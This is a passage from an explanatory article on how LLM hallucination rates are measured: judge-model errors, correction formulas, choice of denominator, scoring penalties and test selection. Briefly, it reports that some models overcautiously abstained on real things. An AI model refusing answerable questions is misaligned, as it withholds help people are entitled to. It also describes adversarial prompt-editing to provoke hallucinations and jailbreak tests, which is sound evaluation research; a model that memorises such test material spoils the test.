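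Judges can also correctly flag an answer for the wrong reason. When the researchers gave GPT-4o altered answers and asked it to mark the replaced term, it succeeded only 47% of the time. Across all the models, 61% of the wrongly marked passages were unrelated in meaning to the actual error. A judge that flags the DNA answer because it misclassifies a different, accurate phrase as the error still gets full credit on a yes-or-no test.

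These models are old, and newer judges have done better on other tasks. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested a judge on 138 responses to programming requests, some of which contained invented software components. The judge caught 93% of the hallucinations that people had labelled, and 89% of its flags were correct. The published figures imply that it wrongly flagged 5 of 93 sound responses. But the researchers rechecked their labels only where the judge disagreed, so they would have missed any mistakes they shared with it. The results therefore probably overstate the judge's accuracy somewhat.

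A judge's measured accuracy also depends on whose labels it is checked against. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two people labelled the same 150 examples. One agreed with 75% of the judge's flags, and the other agreed with 87%.

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (Jang, Joshi and Yu, 2026) tested Gemma-4-31B-it, one of the dental judges, on clinical text. Gemma agreed with two annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, but less well on whether an explanation contradicted itself. This is encouraging for the dental study but doesn't validate Gemma's flags there, because in the clinical test it checked individual claims, often against a reference text, while the dental judges graded whole answers against a short scenario.

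### What a test of detectors needs

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) list seven properties that a collection for testing hallucination detectors should have in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*. Models should have produced the hallucinations naturally, and people should have verified the test labels. The source documents should be long, as they often are in real use. Any labels for training detectors should contain realistic mistakes. The collection should include both claims that contradict the source and claims that the source can't confirm, and it should cover several models and several subjects. None of the 23 earlier collections they examined had all seven properties, so they built one that does, TRIVIA+.

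Their experiments show why the first two properties matter. They trained a small model to detect hallucinations and scored it by F1, which here combines the share of hallucinations caught with the share of flags that were correct. The detector scored 0.996 on HaluEval, for which a model had been told to write wrong answers, but only 0.67 and 0.66 on natural hallucinations in the RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ collections. This is probably because deliberate errors have a recognisable style, which the detector had learned. The *ReFACT* results show that planted errors can still be hard to find if they change only a word or a sentence.

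To test how much human labels matter, Chen and colleagues replaced them with a judge model's labels. A version of the judge with three extra examples in its instructions scored 0.93 against these labels and 0.69 against the human ones. The higher score mostly shows that two versions of the same judge agree with each other.

To find more hallucinations for TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues chose questions on which one model's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1. This selection probably excludes many wrong answers that repeat most of the reference, such as "23 episodes" for "24 episodes". The human labels are also imperfect. Individual annotators were correct about 77% of the time, so the researchers combined several votes for each answer.

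### Correcting the measured rate

The correction in the first section used s for the share of hallucinations that a scorer catches and f for the share of sound answers that it wrongly flags. Papers on judge models often call s the sensitivity and replace f with the specificity, q = 1 − f, which is the share of sound answers that the judge passes. In these terms, with h again as the true rate, the measured rate is

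m = h·s + (1 − h)(1 − q).

Suppose a model hallucinates in 2% of its answers and the judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge correctly flags 18 of the 20 hallucinations and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 sound answers. The measured rate is 6.7%, and 49 of the 67 flags (73%) are false.

The judge in *Refusing the Impossible* had similar error rates, but only 11% of its flags were false, because about a third of the responses in that test were hallucinations. A judge that looks precise on a test with many hallucinations can therefore produce mostly false flags when hallucinations are rare.

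To find h, we first collect the terms that contain it:

m = (1 − q) + h(s + q − 1).

Subtracting 1 − q from both sides and dividing by s + q − 1 gives

h = (m + q − 1)/(s + q − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. In the example, h = (0.067 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017/0.85 = 0.02, which is the true rate.

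With this judge, a model that never invented anything would score 1 − q, or 5%, so the correction would turn any measured rate below 5% into a negative estimate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a judge that decided whether two reviewers had made the same point. That judge had a false-flag rate of 3.2%, so the researchers treated any measured rate below that as zero.

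In practice, testers have to estimate s and q from answers that people have checked, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive a confidence interval that allows for this. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the standard error of h is

√[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − h)²q(1 − q)/n₀ + h²s(1 − s)/n₁] / (s + q − 1),

where n is the number of test answers, n₀ the number of sound answers that people checked and n₁ the number of hallucinations that they checked.

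With 1,000 test answers and 100 checked answers of each kind, the standard error in our example is 2.7 percentage points. The 95% interval for the true rate runs from zero to about 7%, so the test can't distinguish this model from one that never hallucinates. Most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity, so when hallucinations are rare, testers should mostly check sound answers. But even checking 2,000 of them would only narrow the interval to about 0–4%.

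Using human labels to correct a judge may be no better than using the labels alone. Lee and colleagues tried the correction on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two replies, and it reduced the bias for all six models they tested. But they calculated that, for each of seven judges, the human labels alone would have given a less variable estimate. On an easier set of comparisons, correcting a judge had the advantage.

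### Error rates from different kinds of answers

The formula still works if hallucinations are more common in the test than among the checked answers. It fails if the judge's sensitivity or specificity differs between the two sets, because the formula then subtracts the wrong number of false flags and divides by the wrong amount.

To see how much these rates vary, we can calculate them from the precision, recall and accuracy that Chen and colleagues report for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older judge, on four collections.

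| Collection | True hallucination rate (%) | Sensitivity (%) | False-flag rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 50 | 87 | 24 |
| RAGTruth | 18 | 86 | 21 |
| Dolly | 43 | 66 | 27 |
| TRIVIA+ | 35 | 82 | 29 |

Suppose testers measured the judge's error rates on TRIVIA+ and used them to correct its score on RAGTruth. The judge flagged 32% of the RAGTruth answers, and the correction would reduce this to about 6.5%. The true rate was 18%, so an overestimate of 14 points would become an underestimate of nearly 12. The testers might reasonably have expected the error rates to carry over, because both collections contain natural hallucinations in answers based on source documents.

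The problem can be worse when testers compare two models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judge models grade answers to biology exam questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but one judge, Mistral Large, graded it as 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting both scores with the same error rates increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3 that wrongly ruled out any advantage for Gemma.

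The correction failed because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The quantity s + q − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, where zero means the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often. The correction divides by this quantity, so Gemma's small value also magnified any error in the numerator. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points in Qwen's favour to 53 in Gemma's.

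A method called PPI++ did better. It starts with the accuracy on answers that people checked and uses the judge only to adjust that figure, relying less on the judge when the judge is poor. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true difference. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before deciding whether one correction works for both.

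The same caution applies to the dental coaches, where 29 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 39 lone flags were on the Qwen coach. The Qwen coach may have invented more, or the judge may have been more likely to flag its sound answers. Applying a single correction to both coaches would mean assuming that the second explanation is false.

Testers may have too few answers even when they have the right kind. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected the rates from a judge that checked whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, the specificity estimate depended on only three labelled titles, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

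The correction also can't help when the judge flags nothing, because with m = 0 the corrected rate can't be above zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle customer transactions, the judge passed every conversation in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

Finding such misses requires people to read answers that the judge passed. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), the judge had accepted 300 claims, and a second judge disputed 11 of them. Experts read all 11 disputed claims and 89 of the other 289. Disputed claims made up 11% of the claims they read but only 3.7% of the 300, so a simple average would have overstated the miss rate about threefold. The researchers instead weighted the error rate in each group by its share of the 300 claims:

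miss rate = (289/300) × error rate in the other claims + (11/300) × error rate in the disputed claims.

DeShong and colleagues plan to include the answers that only one judge flagged in their expert review. There are 67 of these across the five judges, so experts could read them all. If the experts also read random samples of the answers that several judges flagged and of those that none did, the researchers could weight the groups in the same way and estimate each coach's true hallucination rate.

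## How the denominator changes the rate

Even when a judge model labels every answer correctly, the hallucination rate depends on what testers divide the number of hallucinations by. The first section compared dividing by all questions with dividing by the questions a model attempted. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the company Artificial Analysis, uses a third denominator, the questions the model did not answer correctly. With this denominator, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 72.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model it had tested at the time, although the model gave wrong answers to only about 24% of all questions.

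### How AA-Omniscience works

The original test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, and they are meant to test facts that only an expert would know. Each has one short answer, such as a name or a date. Models can't search the web, and they are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

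A judge model sorts the answers into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The judge should count "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect and "I'm not certain" as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of answers in these four groups, then

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a).

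The net score is 100 if every answer is correct, −100 if every answer is incorrect, and 0 if correct and incorrect answers are equally common. The formula for the hallucination rate does not include correct answers.

Partially correct answers count in the denominator but not in the numerator, so the rate depends on how the judge separates them from incorrect answers. The original instructions are inconsistent about this. Under them, the judge marks "1.5" as incorrect when the reference is NumPy version 1.5.0, although the instructions also describe that answer as correct but incomplete. The judge marks "28.1 million" as partially correct when the reference is a profit of 28 million dollars. For Fable 5.1, about 2.4% of all answers were partially correct. Counting them as incorrect would raise its hallucination rate from 72.6% to 80%.

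In October 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced a version with 3,000 questions. It removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected others, and added new ones. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns against comparing scores directly between the two versions.

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, both at 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers, so Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of all questions wrong. The hallucination rate divides that 12% by the 21% of questions it failed to answer correctly, which gives about 57%.

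### Three rates from the same answers

Here are two invented models that each answered 100 questions, with no partially correct answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 45 |
| Wrong | 22 | 3 |
| Abstained | 10 | 52 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 22/100 = 22% | 3/100 = 3% |
| Wrong answers as a share of attempted questions | 22/90 = 24% | 3/48 = 6% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 22/32 = 69% | 3/55 = 5% |

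Model A answered 22% of all questions incorrectly, and 24% of the answers it gave were wrong. The 69% rate covers only the 32 questions it did not get right, which a user can't identify in advance. It gave wrong answers to about two-thirds of those questions and abstained on the rest.

Model A resembles Fable 5.1, which gave wrong answers to 23.8% of all questions, 25.5% of the questions it attempted and 72.6% of the questions it did not answer correctly.

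A headline announcing that model A "hallucinates 69% of the time" would confuse the last rate with the first. To get from the AA-Omniscience rate to the share of all questions answered wrongly, we have to multiply it by the share not answered correctly:

wrong answers/all questions = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy).

The misreading therefore inflates the share of wrong answers by a factor of 1/(1 − accuracy). That factor is 1.8 for model B, 3.1 for model A and 4.8 for Fable 5.2, so the error is largest for the most accurate models.

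*Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. But it gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which can't both be shares of the same total. The 88% is a share of the 46% of questions the model didn't answer correctly, so the model answered 40% to 41% of all questions wrongly, which fits the article's net score of 13.

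Reading the rate as a share of all questions also overstates how often a model with a low rate hallucinates. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, says the Google model hallucinates "4.2% of the time". But Voss also reports that it answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, so its wrong answers were at most 4.2% of the other 55%, or about 2.3% of all questions. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* avoids this mistake by applying that model's 91% rate only to questions it doesn't know the answer to.

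A low hallucination rate also doesn't mean that a model's answers are trustworthy. Jackson and colleagues reported hallucination rates of 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, and 81% for GPT-5, with accuracies of 16% and 39%. Haiku gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions, compared with 49% for GPT-5, but it also gave fewer correct ones. If we leave out partially correct answers, 58% of the answers Haiku gave were wrong, as were 56% of GPT-5's.

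Headlines that rank models have the same problem. In its headline, *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) calls Carbon the least likely to hallucinate. Carbon does have a lower rate than Fable 5.2 with all three denominators. But the third-lowest rate on the same leaderboard, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a model with fewer than two billion parameters. If such a model answered only 5 questions in 100 correctly, it would get about 8 wrong and abstain on 87, so more than half of its answers would be false.

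### Why a better model can have a higher rate

Suppose model A improves and correctly answers the ten questions on which it had abstained. It now gets 78 right and 22 wrong, and never abstains. Its mistakes are the same as before, but its AA-Omniscience rate rises from 69% to 100%.

Something similar happened on a smaller scale between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, and the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%, but wrong answers rose only from 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions. If that share had stayed at 22.0%, the hallucination rate would still have reached 67%, because Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, leaving fewer in the denominator. Right and wrong answers increased by the same amount, to within rounding, so the net score stayed at about 43.

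Refusing to answer, by contrast, lowers the rate. If model A declined 30 of the questions it had answered correctly, it would have 38 right, 22 wrong and 40 abstentions. Its rate would fall from 69% to 35%, although it would give the same number of false answers. The rate therefore rewards overcaution, which some models showed by abstaining on real things as well as invented ones.

These examples also show why it is risky to interpret the rate as a measure of bluffing. A wrong answer does not prove that the model should have refused, although Artificial Analysis describes the rate as how often a model answers incorrectly when it "should have refused or admitted to not knowing". If a model is 80% sure of each answer, and is right 80% of the time, most users would want it to answer. If it answered 100 questions, it would get 80 right and 20 wrong, and its hallucination rate would be 100%, the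 same as for a model with 99 right answers and one wrong.

One advantage of the AA-Omniscience denominator, which counts only questions not answered correctly, is that the rate stays the same if testers remove questions a model gets right. Removing 40 such questions from model A's test leaves 28 right answers, 22 wrong ones and 10 abstentions. The share of wrong answers rises from 22% to 37% of all questions and from 24% to 44% of attempted ones, but stays at 69% of those not answered correctly. Adding easy questions therefore can't improve the AA-Omniscience rate, though it would improve the other two. The difficulty of the remaining questions still affects the rate, because a model may abstain on a name that wasn't in its training data and guess at one it has only partly learned.

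Dividing by attempts can also mislead, most obviously with the invented names in PhantomBench. No answer about something that doesn't exist can be right, so any model that answered at least once would be wrong on 100% of its attempts, however often it abstained. Dividing by all questions is the only sensible choice for these names.

Artificial Analysis combines accuracy and hallucination in two ways, which can rank models differently. On the net score, model A leads model B by 46 to 42. The company's Intelligence Index, which averages nine tests, gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate (1 minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5%. There, model A earns 6.8 + 1.6 = 8.4 points and model B earns 4.5 + 4.7 = 9.2, so model B leads. A model that refused every question would earn the full 5 points for non-hallucination.

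A developer can therefore raise a model's Index score without improving the model's knowledge. With the current weights, cutting the hallucination rate from 91% to 4% at the same accuracy would add about 4.4 points. For scale, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Carbon took first place with 59 points.

### False claims and flawed responses

An answer to a short factual question usually contains one claim, but a longer response contains several. Testers can therefore measure either the share of claims that are false or the share of responses that contain at least one false claim. OpenAI reported both in the system card, a safety document, that it published with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. With web browsing, about 0.8% of claims were false, and about 5.8% of responses contained an error.

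The second figure is seven times the first, but the two are compatible. If each claim has a probability r of being false, and the errors are independent, the probability that a response with n claims contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

With r = 0.008, this gives 5.5% for seven claims and 6.2% for eight. The two figures are therefore consistent if a typical response contains about seven independent claims.

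Real errors probably aren't independent. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get the birthplace, the employer and the list of books wrong in one response. We can allow for this by counting errors. If the 0.8% is a share of all claims pooled, the average response contains 0.008 × n errors, where n is now the average number of claims per response. That must equal 0.058 times the average number of errors in a flawed response. If each flawed response has one error, n is 0.058/0.008, or 7.25. If flawed responses have two errors on average, n is 14.5. The smallest average that fits the published figures is therefore about seven claims per response.

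The gap between the two rates widens as responses get longer. If errors are independent and 0.8% of claims are false, the share of flawed responses would be as follows.

| Claims in a response | Responses with at least one error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% |
| 7 | 5.5% |
| 20 | 14.8% |
| 50 | 33.1% |
| 100 | 55.2% |

A person who looks up one fact in a response cares mostly about the claim rate, while a person who forwards a whole briefing to a client cares about the response rate. If each briefing makes 100 claims, more than half of the briefings can contain an error even when the claim rate is below 1%.

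The choice of unit can also reverse a comparison between models. If one model makes 5 claims per response and 1% are false, about 4.9% of its responses contain an error. If another makes 20 claims per response and 0.5% are false, about 9.5% of its responses contain an error. The second model is more accurate per claim, but its responses are more likely to contain an error.

Answer length affects claim rates, as it does ROUGE-L, but here the longer answer gains. A response with one false claim out of 5 has a claim rate of 20%. If the model adds 15 obvious truths, the rate falls to 5%, but the user is still misled. The rate also depends on how the scorer splits sentences into claims. "Jane Austen published *Pride and Prejudice* in 1813" could count as one claim about the date or as two, about the author and the date. Splitting true sentences more finely than false ones would lower the rate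 without changing the text.

A claim rate leaves out claims the model declined to make, so it is most like a rate calculated over attempted questions. It can't show whether the model left out something the user needed. A response rate can count complete refusals in its denominator, in which case refusing more often can lower the rate.

### Should tests penalise wrong answers?

In their 2026 *Nature* paper on the birthday question, Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring tests encourages hallucination. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right. Suppose a model is unsure about 40 questions and has a one-in-four chance on each. Guessing every time adds about 10 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and the wrong ones lower its accuracy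 no more than abstaining would.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" found that nine of the ten widely used tests it examined graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, could give partial credit for abstaining. The paper concludes that adding a few special tests for hallucination will not be enough, because developers will still want to do well on the many tests that reward guessing. It recommends changing how the main tests are scored.

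Their proposal is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A right answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A model that wants the highest score should therefore answer only when its confidence is above the threshold. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%.

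Applied to the two invented models, the penalty changes which one is better.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68 | 45 |
| 50% | 1 | 46 | 42 |
| 75% | 3 | 2 | 36 |
| 90% | 9 | −130 | 18 |

The two models tie at a penalty of about 1.2, which corresponds to a threshold of 55%. The table reuses the same answers in every row. In a real test, testers would tell model A the threshold, and it could abstain more often when the penalty was high. Testers would learn more from checking whether it did so than from either model's score at one threshold.

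On AA-Omniscience, answering raises a model's expected net score whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. But the instructions don't state the penalty for a wrong answer, only that admitting ignorance is better than giving one. They therefore don't make clear whether a model that is 70% sure should answer, although the net score favors answering. Some of the difference between models that abstain often and models that rarely do may come from how they interpret the instructions.

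One objection is that a penalty can make refusing look too good. When Jackson and colleagues published their results, only three of 36 models had a positive net score, so a program that refused every question would have come fourth with a score of 0. They suggest that a later version could halve the penalty. But with a half-point penalty, a model raises its expected score by giving any answer with more than a one-third chance of being right, including answers that are 60% likely to be wrong. The better models now score far above zero, so the objection is less pressing.

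The argument also draws a conclusion about what developers actually do, but the mathematics proves only what would maximise a score. Developers choose their own training rewards and don't have to copy the scoring of public tests. The wide range of results on AA-Omniscience shows that they have some freedom. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a hallucination rate of 91%, while Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4%. The two figures may come from different versions of the test, but removing easy questions would not explain such a large drop.

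The drop might even support Kalai and colleagues. Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to its Intelligence Index before Google released Gemini 4 Argon, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the model's gains on the Index partly to lower hallucination. We would expect this if developers respond to scoring, but also if Google had wanted a more cautious model for its customers. We can't distinguish between these explanations from one company's change of direction.

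A penalty also relies on the model's confidence being accurate. If a model is 95% sure of a common misconception, it will answer at a threshold of 90% and lose nine points. The penalty gives developers a reason to improve the model's estimates of its own confidence, but not a method for doing so. A model could also learn to abstain when the instructions mention a penalty and keep guessing when they don't. Ordinary users rarely state a threshold, so a good score under stated penalties is weak evidence about how a model behaves without them.

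Guessing isn't always bad. Artificial Analysis (2025) makes an exception for tasks such as coding new features, where an attempt can be useful even if it might fail. A programmer can run the code and discard it if it doesn't work. Someone who asks for the dose of an unfamiliar drug may have no quick way to check the answer, so a much higher confidence threshold for answering makes sense.

The proposal is hardest to apply to long responses, which don't divide neatly into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The briefing with 100 claims, for example, has a 55% chance of containing at least one error. If a test treated the whole briefing as wrong because of one error, a model following a 50% threshold should refuse to write it, even though, on average, more than 99% of its claims would be true. Penalising each false claim separately avoids this, but lets the model offset the penalties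 by adding obvious truths.

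## Company tests built from difficult prompts

A hallucination rate also depends on which prompts testers choose, and companies often choose prompts that earlier models answered badly. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable public model. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported scores of 4.2% for the model and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an "internal hallucination benchmark". OpenAI changed both figures that afternoon and had restored the original numbers by the following evening.

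### A score that changed twice

*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the announcement. Copies saved between 2:23 and 3:11 p.m. Eastern time gave 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. A copy from 5:20 p.m. gave 2% for Astra and 9.4% for Sol. When the article appeared the next evening, the original figures were back.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the checkpoint (the saved version of the model), the scaffold (the software around it) and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available model performs.

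A few percentage points is a lot of noise for a score of 4.2%. Whether chance could explain the change to 2% depends on the number of prompts, n. If OpenAI had run the test on two separate random samples, the standard error of the difference would be

√[(0.042 × 0.958 + 0.020 × 0.980)/n] ≈ 0.245/√n.

With 200 prompts, this is 1.7 percentage points, so a change of 2.2 points would be unremarkable. With 5,000 prompts, it is 0.35 points, and the same change would be far too large to be chance. Using the same prompts both times would reduce the noise further. But OpenAI did not publish how many prompts it used. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Forlini that the system card gave "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items.

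Chance is also a poor explanation for the pattern, because both models' scores fell by similar amounts and then returned to exactly their old values. OpenAI probably switched between two existing sets of results instead of running the test a third time. Astra compared better with Sol under the temporary figures, which put Sol's rate at 4.7 times Astra's instead of 2.9 times.

OpenAI changed another score too, raising Sol's result on a hacking test from 5.5% to 11.5%. It told Forlini that the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers can't use. It gave no such detail for the hallucination score, and no footnote in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* covers it.

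The announcement also describes its scores as "the maximum at any effort", which presumably means OpenAI tried several reasoning settings and reported the best result. Reporting only the best result can lower the reported hallucination rate even if the settings are equally good. Suppose a model has a true rate of 5% at each of five settings, and testers try each setting on a separate sample of 500 prompts. The lowest of the five measured rates would be about 3.9% on average.

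### What did the 4.2% measure?

The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from ChatGPT conversations that users of its earlier models had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI removed details that could identify the users, then measured how often a new model's response contained any factual error and how often it repeated the flagged one. OpenAI reports that Astra made "substantially fewer factual errors" than Sol, especially at the lowest reasoning settings. It does not say how many conversations it used, or whether people or a judge model graded the responses.

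The 4.2% may come from a different test. OpenAI's announcement lists it under "Alignment", next to tests of whether a model respects restrictions. The text on alignment describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to make inaccurate statements about its own capabilities. That fits the published scores of 4.2% and 12.2%, which differ by a factor of 2.9. A model would presumably fail such a test if it claimed to have a search tool that it lacked, even if it made no errors about the outside world.

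Neither document connects the 4.2% to either test. If the figure comes from the capability test, it does not measure how often Astra invents a date or a citation.

OpenAI says it chose the flagged conversations because they were especially prone to hallucination, and it expects error rates on them to be much higher than in ordinary use by customers. So even if the 4.2% figure comes from these conversations, it doesn't show how often Astra's ordinary responses contain an error.

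### Prompts that an older model got wrong

A test built from an older model's failures can make its successor look better even if the two are equally reliable. Suppose each model consistently fails its own set of 100 prompts out of 1,000, and both models fail 40 of the same prompts. On a test made of the older model's 100 failures, the older model would fail all 100 and its successor only 40.

| Prompts in the test | Old model wrong | New model wrong |
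|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
| The 100 that the old model gets wrong | 100 (100%) | 40 (40%) |
| The 100 that the new model gets wrong | 40 (40%) | 100 (100%) |

A tester would report that the new model makes 60% fewer errors than the old one after collecting the old model's failures, but two and a half times as many after collecting the new model's.

The effect is weaker if some errors are random, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for the same person. The old model would then get some of the collected prompts right on a second attempt. If all errors were random and equally likely on every prompt, both models would get about 10% of the collected prompts wrong, and the selection wouldn't matter.

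The effect of selection on the comparison between Astra and Sol depends on which models made the errors that users flagged, and OpenAI says only that they were "prior models". OpenAI had already used a test of this kind when it launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, and the errors flagged for that test must have come from still older models. Reusing the same conversations for Astra would not have put Sol at a disadvantage, but adding conversations in which users had flagged Sol's errors would have.

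Selection has a stronger effect on the share of responses that repeat the flagged error. A different model will often make a different mistake, so it may rarely repeat the old one even if it is no more accurate. This may be why OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol made only slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated the flagged errors significantly less often. Alternatively, OpenAI may have corrected the reported errors without improving the model much on other facts.

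An earlier result from flagged conversations is hard to interpret for a different reason. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model's claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than those of GPT-5.4. Taken literally, this means at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, because a higher share multiplied by 1.23 would exceed 100%. OpenAI may instead have meant that each claim was 23% less likely to be wrong. The share of responses with an error fell by only 3%, because GPT-5.5 made more claims per response.

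Relying on users to find errors also biases the collection, because people flag only the errors they notice. It probably contains too many obvious mistakes and too few convincing inventions. Some flags will also be wrong because the user was mistaken.

Tests that target older models can produce large gaps between models' scores. OpenAI tested several models on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to break its safety rules. It used attacker programs to write jailbreaks that worked against its past models. For high-risk biology, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the attacks and Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI says it expected the older models to score low because the attackers had targeted similar models.

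Half of the jailbreaks came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, so Astra's high score doesn't just show that it had learned to recognise one attacker's style. But the older models were still at a disadvantage, because the new attacker had also targeted them. A fairer comparison would include an equal number of attacks written against Astra.

### Stress tests aimed at one model

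Researchers can also search for the prompts that a particular model handles worst. In *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) began with 500 questions that a model should answer from a supplied text. The model under test, called the target, answers a question. A judge model scores the answer from 0 (no hallucination) to 100 (complete hallucination) and explains the score. An editor model then uses both to rewrite the question so that the target will hallucinate more.

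For open models, this cycle repeats up to five times, and the researchers keep the question that produced the highest-scoring answer. From the second round on, the target also receives the judge's comments on its last answer and an instruction to hallucinate less.

In the main experiment, the small model Mistral-7B was both target and editor, and Llama-3.1-8B was the judge. The researchers edited each question twice, once to provoke claims the text did not support and once to provoke errors of interpretation or reasoning. The average score rose from 25 to 82 for unsupported claims and from 29 to 79 for the other errors. The researchers judged success mainly by whether an answer moved into a worse category. The editing succeeded in 71% of cases for unsupported claims and 66% for the other errors. When they stopped showing the target the judge's comments, the success rates were 98% and 96%.

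These increases partly come from the method, because keeping the worst of several answers would raise the average score even if the edits did nothing. Testers could measure this effect by asking the original question just as many times and keeping the worst answer. The success rates also depend on the judge, and were only 46% and 39% with Qwen2.5-7B.

Some edits also made the questions unfair. The editor most often cut material from the prompt or removed instructions to avoid unsupported claims. An expert checked 50 edited prompts and found that 7 could no longer be answered from the text and another 8 asked for information beyond it. The 219 prompts that passed stricter automated checks for fairness are better evidence. Mistral made unsupported claims in response to 89 of them (41%), so the search did find real failures.

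Lee and colleagues then gave 200 of the prompts aimed at Mistral-7B to four other models. Mistral-7B scored at least 80 on 107 of the prompts, and the other models did so on 111 to 114. Unlike the old model in the table above, Mistral-7B did no worse than the others. The editing seems to have made the prompts harder for models in general, not just for Mistral-7B.

The models still failed on different prompts. The correlation between any two models' scores was between 0.04 and 0.19. All five models scored 80 or more on only 20 prompts, compared with about 11 expected if their failures were unrelated. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because each model gave only one answer per prompt and the judge makes mistakes. But the result shows that models with similar average scores can have different weaknesses, so a developer who wants to fix a model's failures needs to test that model.

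Lee and colleagues warn that their scores measure how vulnerable a model is to this kind of pressure, not how often it hallucinates in ordinary use.

### From difficult prompts to ordinary use

In the Astra card, OpenAI gives a similar warning about another set of difficult tests, its Production Benchmarks, which use conversations about subjects such as harassment and self-harm. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models had not yet handled well, so the error rates do not represent average traffic. In the GPT-5 system card, it called the conversations "representative of production data". In the Astra card, it says more precisely that they represent "challenging examples from production data".

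GPT-5.5 produced disallowed content in 17.8% of its responses to the difficult harassment prompts. When OpenAI tested the model on conversations broadly representative of ordinary traffic, it estimated that about 0.056% of responses might violate the harassment policy, a rate about 300 times lower. The gap is probably much smaller for hallucination, because few conversations involve harassment, while a model can make a factual error on almost any subject.

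To carry a result from a difficult test over to ordinary use, we need to know how common each kind of request is:

overall rate = sum of (share of requests × rate on that kind).

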